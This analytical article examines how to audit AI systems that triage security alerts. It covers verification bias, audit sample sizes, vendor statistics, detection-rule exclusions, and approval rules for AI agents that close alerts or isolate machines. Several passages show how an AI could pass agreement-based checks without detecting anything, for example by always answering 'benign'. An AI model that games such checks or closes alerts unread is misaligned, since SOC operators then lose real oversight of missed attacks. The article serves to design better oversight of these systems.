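Unlike the alerts in a benchmark, those in a working SOC's logs are not already labeled as attacks or false alarms. Analysts find out which they are by investigating, so they know least about the alerts they close. If nobody re-examines those alerts, a missed attack is recorded only when something else exposes it, such as a user complaint or a ransom note.

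### Why missed attacks improve the score

Suppose an AI sorts 100,000 alerts, 20 of which each come from a different attack. It escalates 1,000 alerts, including 12 of those 20, and closes the rest. Analysts recognise all 12 attacks, and a user's complaint later exposes one of the eight that the AI closed. The SOC's records now show 13 attacks, so the AI appears to have caught 92% of them (12 of 13), when it actually caught 60% (12 of 20).

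Medical researchers call this verification bias. If researchers evaluating a cancer test biopsy only the patients who test positive, they find few of the cancers that the test missed, and the test looks more sensitive than it is. The remedy is to also biopsy some patients who test negative.

The related selective-labels problem arises when a past decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan. A SOC is in a worse position because the bank at least knows that it has no result for the people it refused, while a closed alert usually stays in the SOC's records as benign. The seven undiscovered attacks would therefore mislead any model trained on those records. If the SOC uses the same records to compare products, a better product that escalates one of the seven will be scored as raising a false alarm.

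An audit sample corrects this by giving every closed alert a known chance of re-examination. If the SOC re-examines one in ten of the 99,000 closed alerts, each attack it finds represents about ten. Finding one would suggest that the AI missed ten attacks and caught 12 of 22, or 55%, which is close to the true 60%. But because the AI missed only eight attacks, a sample of 9,900 alerts still has a 43% chance of containing none of them.

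### How many closed alerts to check

If a fraction p of closed alerts come from attacks, the chance that n random checks find no attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n for large samples.

| Checks, all clean | Upper bound on p | Missed attacks this allows per 10,000 closed alerts | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
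| 300 | 1% | 100 | 75 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 750 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 7,500 |

The audit in the last row would take one analyst about four years. The audit in the first row is practical but nearly useless where attacks are rare. If one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, an AI that closed every alert unread would pass a 300-alert audit 97% of the time. But a single miss in 300 is alarming. The upper bound rises only to 1.6%, but the best estimate becomes one in 300, far more than the SOC should expect.

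Twenty checks a day add up to 7,300 a year, and if all are clean, the upper bound is about one in 2,400. These checks can be pooled only if the AI and the alerts stay much the same. The count has to restart when the model changes, and may have to when employees change what they do. *When the whole company adopts AI* (2026), an analysis by the AI triage vendor Intezer, found about 73,000 alerts related to AI use among 16.9 million (0.43%), and the number rose in every full month of the period. An audit from the start of that period would have tested few such alerts.

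The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every attack they check. If they recognise only a share s of attacks, the upper bound becomes roughly 3/(n × s). For example, if auditors who catch half of attacks find none in 300 alerts, the upper bound on the attack rate is roughly 2%. A SOC can estimate s by planting simulated attacks in the sample.

Sampling alerts also favours noisy attacks. An attack that raised 1,000 closed alerts is about 1,000 times as likely to appear in a small sample as one that raised a single alert, although the quiet one may do more damage. A SOC can reduce this distortion by grouping the closed alerts by computer and day, then sampling the groups.

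### Sampling by risk, and hiding the first verdict

An auditor could check more closely the alerts that agents closed after an empty search, because in the ALERT-BENCH tests agents that did this were no more reliable than chance. The auditor could do the same for alerts involving administrators' accounts or critical servers, and for rare types of alert.

Suppose an AI closes 10,000 alerts in a month and ten of them come from attacks. Eight of the ten are in a risky group of 500 alerts, and the other two are among the remaining 9,500. The SOC can check at most 300 of the closed alerts.

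| | 300 at random | 200 risky, 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one missed attack | 26% | 98% |
| Missed attacks still possible if all 300 are clean | About 100 | About 280 among the others alone |

Concentrating on the risky group makes the audit much better at finding attacks but worse at ruling them out elsewhere. It also makes the estimate unstable, because an attack found in the risky group represents 2.5 attacks, while one found among the others represents 95. If the SOC has misjudged which alerts are risky, it will check mostly the wrong ones. Auditors who want to both find misses and estimate their number therefore need to keep a reasonable share of the sample for ordinary closures.

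Auditors should judge each alert before they see the AI's verdict, since analysts in Bono's trial missed far more attacks when they saw a false benign verdict. The sample should include some escalated alerts, because an auditor who knows that it contains only closed alerts can infer the AI's verdict even when it is hidden. Auditors should work from the logs, not the AI's summary, and do so while the logs still exist.

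### Expel's daily inspection

Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe how Expel, a company that monitors its customers' security, adapted acceptance sampling, a manufacturing method in which inspectors check part of a batch to decide whether the whole batch is good enough. The article illustrates the real process with partly made-up numbers. On a typical day, Expel's analysts received about 500 alerts, investigated about 33 in depth and found two or three incidents. Each day, an inspector drew 20 of the 500 alerts at random, from both day and night shifts, and checked the analysts' work against a checklist. The inspector did the same for five investigations and every incident.

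Expel sets the sample size using inspection level I of ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting goods. According to Instron's software help page *Enter values for acceptance sampling*, level II is the default, and level I is for cases that don't need to tell good batches from bad as reliably.

Peters and Hencinski give the limit as four defects in 20 alerts. If so, a day's alerts would still pass 63% of the time when analysts had mishandled a fifth of them. But the same limit appears next to a sample of three incidents, so it may be the standard's quality limit of 4% defective, which would permit fewer defects.

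Either way, the scheme can reveal sloppy or inconsistent work, but it was not built to find rare missed attacks. For example, the inspections showed that analysts investigated Amazon cloud alerts in different ways, so Expel automated part of that work. If analysts wrongly closed one attack in every 10,000 alerts that reached them, they would miss one every 20 days, and the daily sample would include one about every 500 days.

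Microsoft's *Acceptance sampling*, a guide to its software for manufacturers, notes that a single critical defect, such as one that makes a product unsafe, can lead to rejection of the whole batch. Similarly, a SOC could allow a few clerical defects, such as incomplete reports, but investigate the whole process whenever an audit finds a missed attack.

Another gap in Expel's sample is that inspectors draw only from the 500 alerts that people see, after its detection software has reduced millions of events to those 500. The scheme therefore checks the analysts' work but not the software's decisions about what to show them. A SOC that copied the scheme after letting an AI agent close alerts would have to add the agent's closures to the batch to check them.

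### Four years of alerts at a research centre

The best independent measurement of what a SOC's alerts contain comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts that the Center's network monitoring tool raised between April 2018 and July 2022, and compared them with the SOC's own reports on successful attacks.

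The tool raised about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020. By December 2020, the SOC had better rules and a system that automatically blocked the addresses responsible for certain alerts, and the tool averaged about 25,000 alerts a day from then on. The automatic system handled 45% of those, leaving about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Examining each one for a minute would have taken 229 hours a day, so the team can't have examined most of them individually.

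Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempts that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

This is the source of the base rate of one in 10,000 that Ndichu and colleagues cite, and it depends almost entirely on a single break-in. In November 2021, an attacker entered a database server through an account with no password, then used the server to scan and attack other networks. The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks in 578 days; this one raised 1,101 of them, and the other two raised 13. Without the break-in, the rate would have been about one alert in 1.1 million.

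The alerts also gave little warning of the break-in. The attacker's address had raised five alerts by scanning the centre on five days about a month earlier, but they had not attracted attention. No other alert fired before or during the initial compromise. The next came when the server began scanning 250 outside machines at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst recognised the intrusion at 7:11. Yang and colleagues note that an attacker who stayed quiet after breaking in could have been hard to detect.

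Four of the 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022 were discovered without the network alerts. Users reported two, and other people or tools exposed the other two. In three of the four cases, the attacker stole a small amount of data or sent a few phishing emails. In the fourth, someone used a stolen account to install cryptocurrency-mining software on the centre's computers. After this discovery, the SOC wrote a rule to detect mining, which later caught an internal user doing it.

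The 0.01% figure is itself subject to verification bias, because the list of attacks contains only those that somebody found. Nearly a quarter of the alerts remained unexplained even after the researchers worked through the categories with two of the SOC's analysts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these could come from attacks the SOC missed. If one unexplained alert in 10,000 did, the study would have missed about 340 attack alerts. At one in 1,000, it would have missed about 3,400, more than it found in total. Examining a random sample of the unexplained alerts could have narrowed this range, but the researchers compared the alerts' statistical patterns instead.

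The researchers scored each computer by how rare its combination of alert types was that day. All three attacks in the later period involved computers with unusually high scores. Three attacks are too few to justify closing every alert from low-scoring computers, but the score could help an auditor define the risky group to examine first.

Most benign triggers were far more predictable. About 94% came from three causes: security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences, failures of the logging system, and outside organisations' websites hosted on the centre's own addresses. These are good candidates for suppression. Others were hard to identify because nobody had documented them. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the automatic blocking system.

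The SOC had designed that system to act only on high-confidence patterns, yet Yang and colleagues classified about 39% of the alerts it handled as benign triggers. Matching a precise pattern was therefore a poor guide to whether activity was malicious, which matters for automated remediation. This does not mean that 39% of the system's blocks did harm, because one address can raise thousands of alerts and blocking a hired tester may do little harm.

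Merging alerts removed evidence that a later audit would need. To save space, the monitoring tool combined a scan of many computers into one alert and dropped the list of targets. The researchers recovered the targets from connection logs, which raised the number of affected addresses from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre keeps those logs for only two years, so the researchers could not recover targets for the earlier period. For two of the 11 attacks, the alerts themselves were missing from the archive.

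The centre runs an open research network, where legitimate users may connect from anywhere, and the data exclude alerts from individual computers. A bank's alerts would probably look different. The data also end in July 2022, before language-model agents entered SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues, who searched the literature up to 2026, give this study as the only example in their evidence scheme of a field measurement of real SOC data without an intervention. The larger analyses since then come from vendors.

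### Intezer's 25 million alerts

Intezer's *Analysis of over 25M security alerts* (2026) found that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert that the original tool had rated low-severity or informational. Intezer sells an AI system that investigates every alert, including the low-severity ones that many SOCs leave unread.

*Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026), an article by one of the company's marketers, concludes that a typical organisation with 450,000 alerts a year fails to investigate about 50 real threats. The Hacker News, a security news site, gives the number as 54 and describes it as 1% of the 450,000, but 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. The calculation makes sense only if the organisation has about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year and 1% of those begin with a low-severity alert. Neither article states the 5,400.

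That would be 15 incidents a day, or 1.2% of all alerts, more than 100 times the rate of attack alerts at the Illinois centre. Some of the difference may be real, because Schonberg covers email and individual computers as well as networks. But "incident" probably includes many events that the centre would not have counted as a successful attack. The 54 missed threats therefore can't all be counted as breaches, although The Hacker News puts them under a heading about one missed breach a week.

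Schonberg writes that 1.9% of low-severity and informational alerts on endpoints (individual computers) were real incidents. The Hacker News gives nearly the same number as the share of endpoint incidents that began with such alerts. The Hacker News version fits the other figures better, because Schonberg's would mean that the 54 missed threats correspond to only about 2,800 low-severity endpoint alerts among the 450,000, which seems very few.

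The main finding is fairly reassuring about severity ratings, because a SOC that examined every alert of medium severity or above and ignored the rest would still see the first alert of about 99% of the incidents. Some of the remaining 1% would trigger a more severe alert later, though possibly after the damage had begun.

Whether the last 1% is worth pursuing depends on how much time or money the investigation takes. If half of the 450,000 alerts were low-severity and an analyst spent 15 minutes on each of those, finding the 54 threats would take about 1,040 hours per threat. At AIDA's cost of $0.11 per alert in ALERT-BENCH, finding them would cost about $460 per threat. This supports Intezer's argument for letting machines investigate such alerts, provided that the machine detects the threats and adds few false alarms.

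The second headline finding is that some computers were still infected after a security tool had marked their alerts as resolved. Intezer scanned the memory of computers behind 82,000 alerts and found active infections in 2,600 cases. According to The Hacker News, the endpoint tool had marked 51% of these as mitigated. Schonberg gives a figure of 1.6% of scans, which appears to be the same result, since 51% of 2,600 is about 1,330, or 1.6% of 82,000.

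Calculating the failure rate of automated remedies, which the 51% does not measure, requires knowing how many of the 82,000 alerts the tool had marked as mitigated. The failure rate would be about 2% if that number was 60,000, and about 13% if it was 10,000. Neither article gives the number or explains how the company chose which computers to scan. If it scanned mostly suspicious ones, the infection rate it found would be higher than the rate among all computers with resolved alerts. Some of the infections may also have been authorised tests, because the malware in memory included Mimikatz, Cobalt Strike and Meterpreter, which both criminals and hired testers use.

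Even so, 1,330 infections on computers that a tool had reported as safe are a good reason to verify remedies. A SOC could scan a random sample of computers after each type of automated remedy and publish the percentage of sampled computers on which the remedy failed.

Intezer describes its customers as more than 150 of the world's most targeted enterprises. These customers chose to buy its product and may attract more attacks than other organisations. The company also benefits commercially from evidence that unread alerts are dangerous. Both facts make it risky to apply the counts to a typical organisation, though neither makes the counts wrong.

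A more serious problem is that the company's own system decided which alerts counted as confirmed incidents. The system escalates fewer than 2% of alerts to people, and The Hacker News reports that its verdicts are 98% accurate. If 1.2% of alerts are incidents, closing every alert unread would be right 98.8% of the time. At the typical organisation, a 2% error rate would produce 9,000 wrong verdicts a year, more than the 5,400 incidents. If the system missed some attacks among low-severity alerts, the 1% would not include them, and the true share could be higher. Only a blind audit of the alerts the system closed could show how much higher.

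### Exclusions that stay in place

Even a thorough audit of closed alerts cannot find attacks that raised no alert because of an exclusion. An exclusion is an exception in a detection rule that suppresses alerts for certain activity, such as a deployment tool running encoded PowerShell.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, measured how often anyone removes such exclusions. They used SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations convert for their own tools, because its history records every change. Over nine years, 8,234 revisions changed the logic of 2,355 rules. By their software's count, 1,642 of these revisions added exclusions and 304 removed them. Of the rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up excluding more than at the start and 37 excluding less. The typical rule was 16 months old when it gained an exclusion, so the additions were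 not just initial adjustments to new rules.

To estimate how long exclusions last, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran followed 1,584 of them, using a statistical method that accounts for exclusions still in place when the data end. An estimated 86.7% remained in force after three years, and about three-quarters of removals happened in the first year. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that analysts review a rule when it raises an alert, and that an exclusion prevents the alerts that would prompt them to reconsider it. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, exclusions are a pure case of the selective-labels problem.

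One rule detects programs that load a Windows component for managing backup copies, as ransomware often does just before it encrypts files. The rule gained 27 exclusions, and the software counted three as removed, but the maintainers had replaced each of those three with a near-identical one that differed only in spelling. In October 2022, they also excluded everything in the Program Files folders, with a comment telling users to replace that exclusion with the specific applications they run. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

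The researchers found no sign that maintainers were quicker to revisit an exclusion when it applied to the only rule covering an attack technique. Of 71 such exclusions, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on other rules. With only eight removals in the smaller group, the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

How much an exclusion helps an attacker depends on what it matches. Some exclusions name a file in a protected Windows folder, so an attacker needs high privileges to use them. Others match any file with a certain name or any path with a certain ending, so an attacker can satisfy them by choosing a file's name and location. Of 5,336 file names and paths in the exclusions, 64% were of this easier kind. The collection is public, so attackers can read it.

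Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did not observe any attacker using an exclusion, nor did they examine any company's actual rules, which may differ from the public set. They cite an earlier experiment in which researchers evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules on a real company network, but that experiment did not test these exclusions.

Their check on their own software also shows the limits of a small audit sample. One of the researchers labelled 120 revisions without seeing the commit messages, and from these labels they estimate that the software found 91% of the revisions that added exclusions. The software had detected no change to the exclusions in most revisions (5,861). The researcher reached a decision on only 13 of these and found no misses. Zero misses in 13 gives an upper bound of 21%, or about 1,200 missed exclusions, in which case the software would have found only about half.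 The count of 1,642 is therefore much less certain than the 91% estimate suggests.

Reviewing every exclusion would be impractical, so the researchers propose starting with those that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. There were 657 of these, or 12% of the file names and paths. They also recommend giving each exclusion an expiry date, so that someone must decide whether to keep it.

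A SOC can also test an exclusion against its own logs. It reruns the rule on last month's records without the exclusion, and analysts examine a sample of the matches as if they were new alerts. For the deployment tool, most matches would be the same command on hundreds of laptops, and the analysts should concentrate on the few that differ. If the tool ran a command on only one laptop, or at an hour when nobody had scheduled an update, an attacker may have been using it.

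## Deployed practice: what AI may close or remedy without approval

A person writes an exclusion into a rule once, whereas AI triage products make a similar decision for each alert. Their default settings determine how many of those decisions a person sees. Microsoft's triage agent closes alerts by itself but cannot act on computers or accounts, while its attack disruption system cuts off computers and accounts without approval.

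### Closing alerts by default

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, the product in Bono's trial, runs whenever an employee reports a suspicious email. According to Microsoft's documentation, it analyses the text, opens links and files in a safe environment, examines screenshots and searches the organisation's other security data. It then follows the resolve-benign protocol. If it classifies the email as harmless, it labels the alert a false positive and resolves it. If it classifies the email as malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. The documentation doesn't describe a third outcome for doubtful emails or a minimum confidence for closing an alert.

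Microsoft has since renamed the product the Security Alert Triage Agent and is extending it beyond email. According to Microsoft's current documentation, a preview version covers more than 50 kinds of cloud alert and three kinds of identity alert. Some of these are more serious than a reported email, which is usually only an attempt. A reverse shell, for example, gives an outsider control of a machine, so an alert about one may mean the attacker is already inside. Bono tested the agent only with emails, so his results may not apply to these other alerts.

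The agent's permissions allow it to read security data and manage alerts, so the worst it can do directly is close the wrong alert. An analyst has to open the resolved alert to notice the mistake, and can then reverse the closure by changing the classification. For email alerts, the analyst can also write a correction that the agent applies to similar cases later.

The agent also ignores any alert that another rule has already resolved. Microsoft has a built-in rule that automatically resolves user-reported emails, and customers must switch it off before they use the agent. If they don't, the agent never examines those emails.

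Microsoft's advertised results don't include the agent's miss rate. Microsoft (2026) claims that the agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". In Bono's trial, that ratio was for attacks found per minute of analyst time. Analysts without the agent found 79% of the attacks, so analysts with it could not have found 6.5 times as many. Microsoft also advertises verdicts that are 77% more accurate. If that figure comes from the same trial, it can't refer to the share of correct verdicts, because unaided analysts were right about 68% of the time and a 77% increase would exceed 100%.

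### Faster work at 177 organisations

Microsoft's evidence from working SOCs is older and concerns an assistant, not an agent that closes alerts. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), by three Microsoft researchers, compared 89 organisations that adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not. Copilot summarised incidents, explained suspicious scripts and suggested responses, but analysts resolved the incidents themselves.

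The study matched the organisations by industry, country, market segment and number of security licences. It measured the time between an analyst opening an incident and marking it resolved, for 95,522 incidents between March and August 2024. Relative to the comparison group, adopters were 3% slower in the first month after adoption, 13% faster in the second and 30% faster from the third month onward. Only the 30% difference was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.0487). Its published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 51%.

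Selection may explain part of the gain. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that a SOC may buy Copilot because its budget has grown, and that the larger budget may also pay for more analysts, other software and training. The organisations that expect to benefit most are also the most likely to buy it. The study included only adopters that had used Copilot at least 200 times, which leaves out those that tried it and gave up. Lowering the threshold to 100 uses barely changed the estimate, however.

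The analysis covers only incidents resolved within 12 hours and does not measure whether analysts resolved them correctly. Mistakenly closing real attacks sooner would also shorten the average resolution time. The study is therefore moderate evidence that an assistant saves time, but it offers no evidence about what a SOC may safely leave to software.

### A classifier that copies analysts' decisions

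*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that closes most of the alerts in a large managed SOC and, unusually, continually samples the alerts it closes. The system runs at Sophos, a security company that monitors other organisations' networks and employs two of the three authors.

AACT predicts whether a Sophos analyst would add an alert to an investigation, which the company would then send to the customer with suggested remedies. It first assigns the alert to one of about 4,000 categories, based on the detection rule or title. It then calculates how often analysts investigated earlier alerts in that category:

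investigation rate = alerts investigated / alerts resolved

AACT calculates this rate for the past day, week and month, both at that customer and across all customers. It repeats the calculation for every user, computer and address in the alert and keeps the highest rate. It also measures how long ago the category last appeared at the customer. A gradient-boosted model, which adds together many small decision trees, turns these values into a probability. If the probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert before any analyst sees it.

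Suppose analysts closed all 40 encoded-PowerShell alerts at one customer last month because the customer's deployment tool caused them. AACT would probably give the next one a low score even if a Word document had started PowerShell this time, unless the user or laptop had recently appeared in an investigation. AACT does not decode the command or search the logs, so an alert it closes remains uninvestigated, although the decision is based on far more past cases than a fixed rule is.

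In six months of live use, AACT handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. Sophos sets the threshold for closing alerts according to the false-negative rate it will accept. To estimate that rate, AACT sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, drawn equally from every category so that rare kinds appear. The sample also provides training data that isn't affected by the model's own closures.

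The number of alerts AACT wrongly closed depends on what the 1.36% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the alerts that deserved investigation, AACT wrongly closed nearly 6,000 alerts in six months. This assumes that 13.5% of all alerts deserved investigation, which is the share analysts investigated in a separate six-month dataset. If the 1.36% is a percentage of the alerts AACT closed, the number is about 26,000. Turcotte and colleagues put the rate at less than one wrong closure per customer per week, which is consistent with either number if Sophos has enough customers.

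In all but two cases of wrong closure, the same attack reportedly raised other alerts that AACT did not close, so AACT hid far fewer attacks than alerts. Both exceptions arose because analysts had mislabelled alerts. This is reassuring, but it covers only the wrong closures that somebody discovered.

This measurement treats the judgments of Sophos's own analysts as correct, so it counts no error when AACT closes an attack that an analyst would also have closed. The analysts' screen normally shows AACT's score, from 0 to 10, beside each alert. If the score also appears on sampled alerts, reviewers may accept low scores too easily. In Bono's trial, analysts shown a false benign verdict missed 46% of attacks. If Sophos's reviewers missed the same share, a true miss rate of about 2.5% would be measured as 1.36%. Sophos could avoid this by hiding the score on sampled alerts.

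An attacker can fool AACT by using a technique whose alerts the customer's analysts already close every day. Turcotte and colleagues consider AACT a low-risk target for attackers because fooling it would require activity that analysts repeatedly label benign, but an attacker doesn't have to create that history of benign labels.

As in the benchmarks, a much simpler method did nearly as well on simulated data. In the AIT data, AACT missed 9.0% of attack alerts, while a baseline that used only each category's recent share of malicious alerts missed 12.4% for the same number of alerts closed. Turcotte and colleagues attribute the small gap to the simplicity of the AIT data. On Sophos's own alerts, AACT beat a similar baseline.

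### When 90% agreement is not enough

AACT learns to agree with analysts. A SOC can also use agreement more directly, by having an AI judge one class of alerts alongside its analysts and automating closure for that class once the two agree 90% of the time. This rule is easy to measure and to explain to managers, but an AI can easily pass it without detecting anything.

Microsoft says 90% of emails reported as phishing are harmless, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025). A program that always answered "benign" would therefore be right 90% of the time, which is enough to qualify. The table compares this program with two hypothetical agents on 1,000 reported emails, 100 of them malicious, assuming analysts are always right.

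| | Attacks missed | False alarms | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "benign" | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 0 |
| Cautious about raising alarms | 40 | 10 | 95.0% | 0.68 |
| Cautious about closing | 5 | 108 | 88.7% | 0.57 |

The rule rejects only the agent that catches 95 of the 100 attacks. Where one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, a stricter threshold would not help, because the program that always answers "benign" would reach 99.99% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, so that program scores zero. But kappa counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so the agent that misses 40 attacks still scores higher than the one that catches 95.

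A better rule uses only the alerts that turn out to be attacks. Establishing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 independent attacks. If 10% of reported emails are malicious, the SOC would collect that many from about 590 reports. If one in 10,000 alerts is an attack, it would need about 590,000 alerts, so it would have to plant simulated attacks.

Some advice on when to trust an agent is based on the wrong kind of error. UnderDefense's *Human in the Loop SOC Design* (2026), a guide from a company that sells monitoring, recommends giving agents more autonomy only on "measured false-positive performance". That is a sensible test for an agent that isolates computers, but it is nearly the opposite of what a SOC needs for one that closes alerts, because an agent that closes every alert has no false positives.

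Analysts are not a fixed standard either. Chen and colleagues argue that changing triage criteria are a more fundamental problem than staffing, and cite interviews in which SOC managers and analysts disagreed. Agreement with the AI can also rise because the analysts have changed. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports that the more analysts shaped their AI companion's behaviour, the more comfortable they became trusting its output. Their trust may be justified, but an agreement rate alone cannot show whether the AI has improved or the analysts have stopped challenging it.

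After a class becomes automatic, the comparison ends unless the SOC keeps sending some alerts to people, as Sophos does.

### Whether investigating every alert solves the coverage problem

Sellers of AI triage often present coverage as the main benefit. Wei and colleagues note that companies such as Radiant Security and Dropzone AI advertise end-to-end investigation. *Automated Remediation in the SOC* (Kohgadai, 2026) makes the case in detail for Prophet Security, where Kohgadai is director of product marketing. A senior analyst may need 20 minutes to investigate a suspicious login properly. At that rate, 1,000 alerts a day would take about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts, so a human team investigates only a small minority of them. Kohgadai proposes an AI that fully investigates every alert and records the evidence for each verdict.

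An alert that expires unread can't reveal an attack, and Intezer's data suggest that a few incidents do begin with low-severity alerts. Software investigations cost about 11 cents each in Tsegai and colleagues' tests, so an organization can afford to run them on alerts that would be too expensive for people to examine. Unlike a backlog of unread alerts, the software also leaves a record that an auditor can check.

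The objection is that coverage measures how many alerts are investigated, not how many attacks are recognised. In the ALERT-BENCH tests every design examined every alert, so coverage was complete, yet the five common designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. Coverage also counts a thin investigation the same as a thorough one. Tsegai and colleagues instruct AIDA's Judge to report a confidence of 0.5 to 0.7 when a verdict is the most likely one but the evidence is thin, and an alert judged benign at that confidence still closes.

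"Every alert" also leaves out the types that a product does not support and any activity that an exclusion kept from raising an alert.

The value of wider coverage depends on whether the AI reads alerts that analysts neglect or replaces analysts on alerts they already read. Suppose ten attacks each trigger one of 10,000 alerts. Analysts read the 1,000 highest-ranked alerts, which include seven of the attacks, and recognise 90% of the attacks they see, so they find 6.3 on average. If an AI instead investigates all 10,000 alerts and escalates 60% of the attacks for analysts to confirm, the SOC finds only 5.4 on average, despite full coverage.

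If analysts keep reading the top 1,000 alerts and the AI investigates only the other 9,000, the average rises to 7.9. At AIDA's false-alarm rate of 1.2%, the AI would also send the analysts about 108 harmless alerts, which they could make time for by reading slightly fewer of the ranked alerts. The claim about coverage is therefore strongest for alerts nobody would have opened. For the rest, a vendor has to show that its agent recognises attacks at least as well as the people it replaces.

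### Containing an attack without asking

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption acts on a compromised computer or account during an attack. According to Microsoft's documentation, the software combines signals from computers, email, accounts and cloud applications into one incident, identifies what the attacker controls, and then cuts it off. It can stop other computers from communicating with a suspicious one, disable an account, block a user's access to protected devices, or isolate a computer from nearly all network traffic. The isolation feature is still in preview.

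Microsoft states a confidence level of at least 99% for containment. It defines this as the precision of its detectors on real production data, which does not measure how many attacks they miss. Microsoft decides which detections were correct by combining model output, correlation across products and expert judgement, so the assessment of its software depends partly on that software.

The 99% figure is for precision, which counts mistakes only among the cases in which the system acts. If a company sees 50 containments a year, 99% precision implies one mistake every two years. UnderDefense objects that 99% accuracy still means thousands of wrong actions a day when agents make millions of decisions, but this assumes that 1% of all decisions are wrong. The figure is also an average across Microsoft's customers, and a company with unusual administrative scripts could have a much higher error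 rate.

Customers may not realise that attack disruption acts without approval even when they have set automated investigations to wait for an analyst. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, a device group on the "semi" level still allows disruption without manual approval. To exclude the group, an administrator has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft recommends only for a limited number of devices. Customers can also exclude particular users, devices and addresses.

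Analysts can undo every action. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that once they have dealt with the risk, they can release a device or re-enable an account from a central list of actions. Other software can undo an action by accident. The configuration guide warns that a script that regularly re-enables the accounts of all active employees could let an attacker back in.

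Automatic isolation is also limited to workstations and ends by itself after a set time. Microsoft describes how the system isolated a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, 128 seconds after the first high-severity alert. About 102 of those seconds passed before the system decided to act. According to Microsoft's timeline, the malicious file had contacted the attacker's server and retrieved its next stage before that alert, so the 128 seconds leave out part of the attack. This is a single success that Microsoft selected, but few SOCs could get an analyst's approval in two minutes.

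Automated responses can also have company-wide effects that operators don't immediately understand, as a researcher warns in a news story reposted by longform.social.

### Matching approval to the action

The usual scheme requires more approval when an action is harder to reverse, affects more people or systems, or touches a more important asset. Kohgadai combines the last two into "blast radius", meaning the harm an action does if the verdict is wrong, and considers it alongside confidence in the verdict. He would automate actions with a small blast radius and high confidence. Actions with a medium blast radius would also run immediately, but an analyst would be notified and could reverse them with one click. A person would decide on actions that affect production servers and service accounts. If confidence is low, he would have the SOC improve the detection rule before automating anything.

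UnderDefense sorts actions mainly by whether they can be reversed. Its agents may read data freely and may make reversible changes if they notify someone, but they must wait for approval before taking an irreversible step. UnderDefense counts isolating a computer as irreversible, although Microsoft does this automatically and an analyst can reconnect the computer in moments. The two companies mean different things by "reverse". Reconnecting a computer restores its network access but doesn't recover what its owner missed while offline, such as a sales call.

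A firewall rule can be reversible and still be too risky to add without approval. UnderDefense lists adding one as a reversible change that needs no approval, but Kohgadai points out that blocking a supplier's address could interrupt a company's payments, and he places such a block in his most dangerous group.

The table shows three actions with invented values. As in the earlier example of confirmation, the reviewer approves 90% of correct actions and 50% of wrong ones, and each review reduces the value by 0.5. The last two columns show the average value per action.

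| Action and probability of an attack | Benefit if right | Damage if wrong | Lost by waiting | Act at once | Confirm first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an email, 90% | 20 | 1 | 5 | 18 | 12 |
| End a login session, 90% | 50 | 10 | 20 | 44 | 23 |
| Isolate a production server, 90% | 500 | 5,000 | 50 | −50 | 114 |
| Isolate a production server, 99% | 500 | 5,000 | 50 | 445 | 375 |

Letting software quarantine an email without approval is easy to justify. The recipient could open the message before an analyst approves the quarantine, and a message quarantined by mistake only arrives late. But a faulty verdict about one supplier could hold back thousands of messages, so a SOC should limit how many the software may quarantine in an hour before a person checks.

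When AI ends an employee's login session, the employee can usually sign in again in a minute, so the AI can reasonably do this immediately and notify an analyst. It may not be enough, though, because an attacker who knows the password can also sign in again, and forcing a new password is more disruptive. Kohgadai notes that ending the session of a service account, which a program uses instead of a person, can stop a production system. The approval rule should therefore depend more on the account than on the action.

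For the production server, confirmation is best at 90% and immediate isolation is best at 99%. Kohgadai would keep isolation of such servers manual even at very high confidence. In this example, that makes sense only if the damage is much greater than 5,000 or if the 99% is not believable for servers. It is reasonable to doubt the 99%, because administrators do many things on servers that resemble an attack, and a precision measured mostly on other machines would not reflect that.

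Approval also has to arrive in time. At 90%, confirmation is no longer worthwhile if more than about 190 of the 500 are lost to waiting. If ransomware starts at 3 a.m. and the person who can approve a response wakes at 7, approval comes too late to protect anything. A SOC that requires approval for servers needs either someone on call with the authority to give it or a milder action that software may take first. Microsoft partly takes the second approach. For critical assets, it blocks specific kinds of traffic to stop an attack from spreading without disrupting work.

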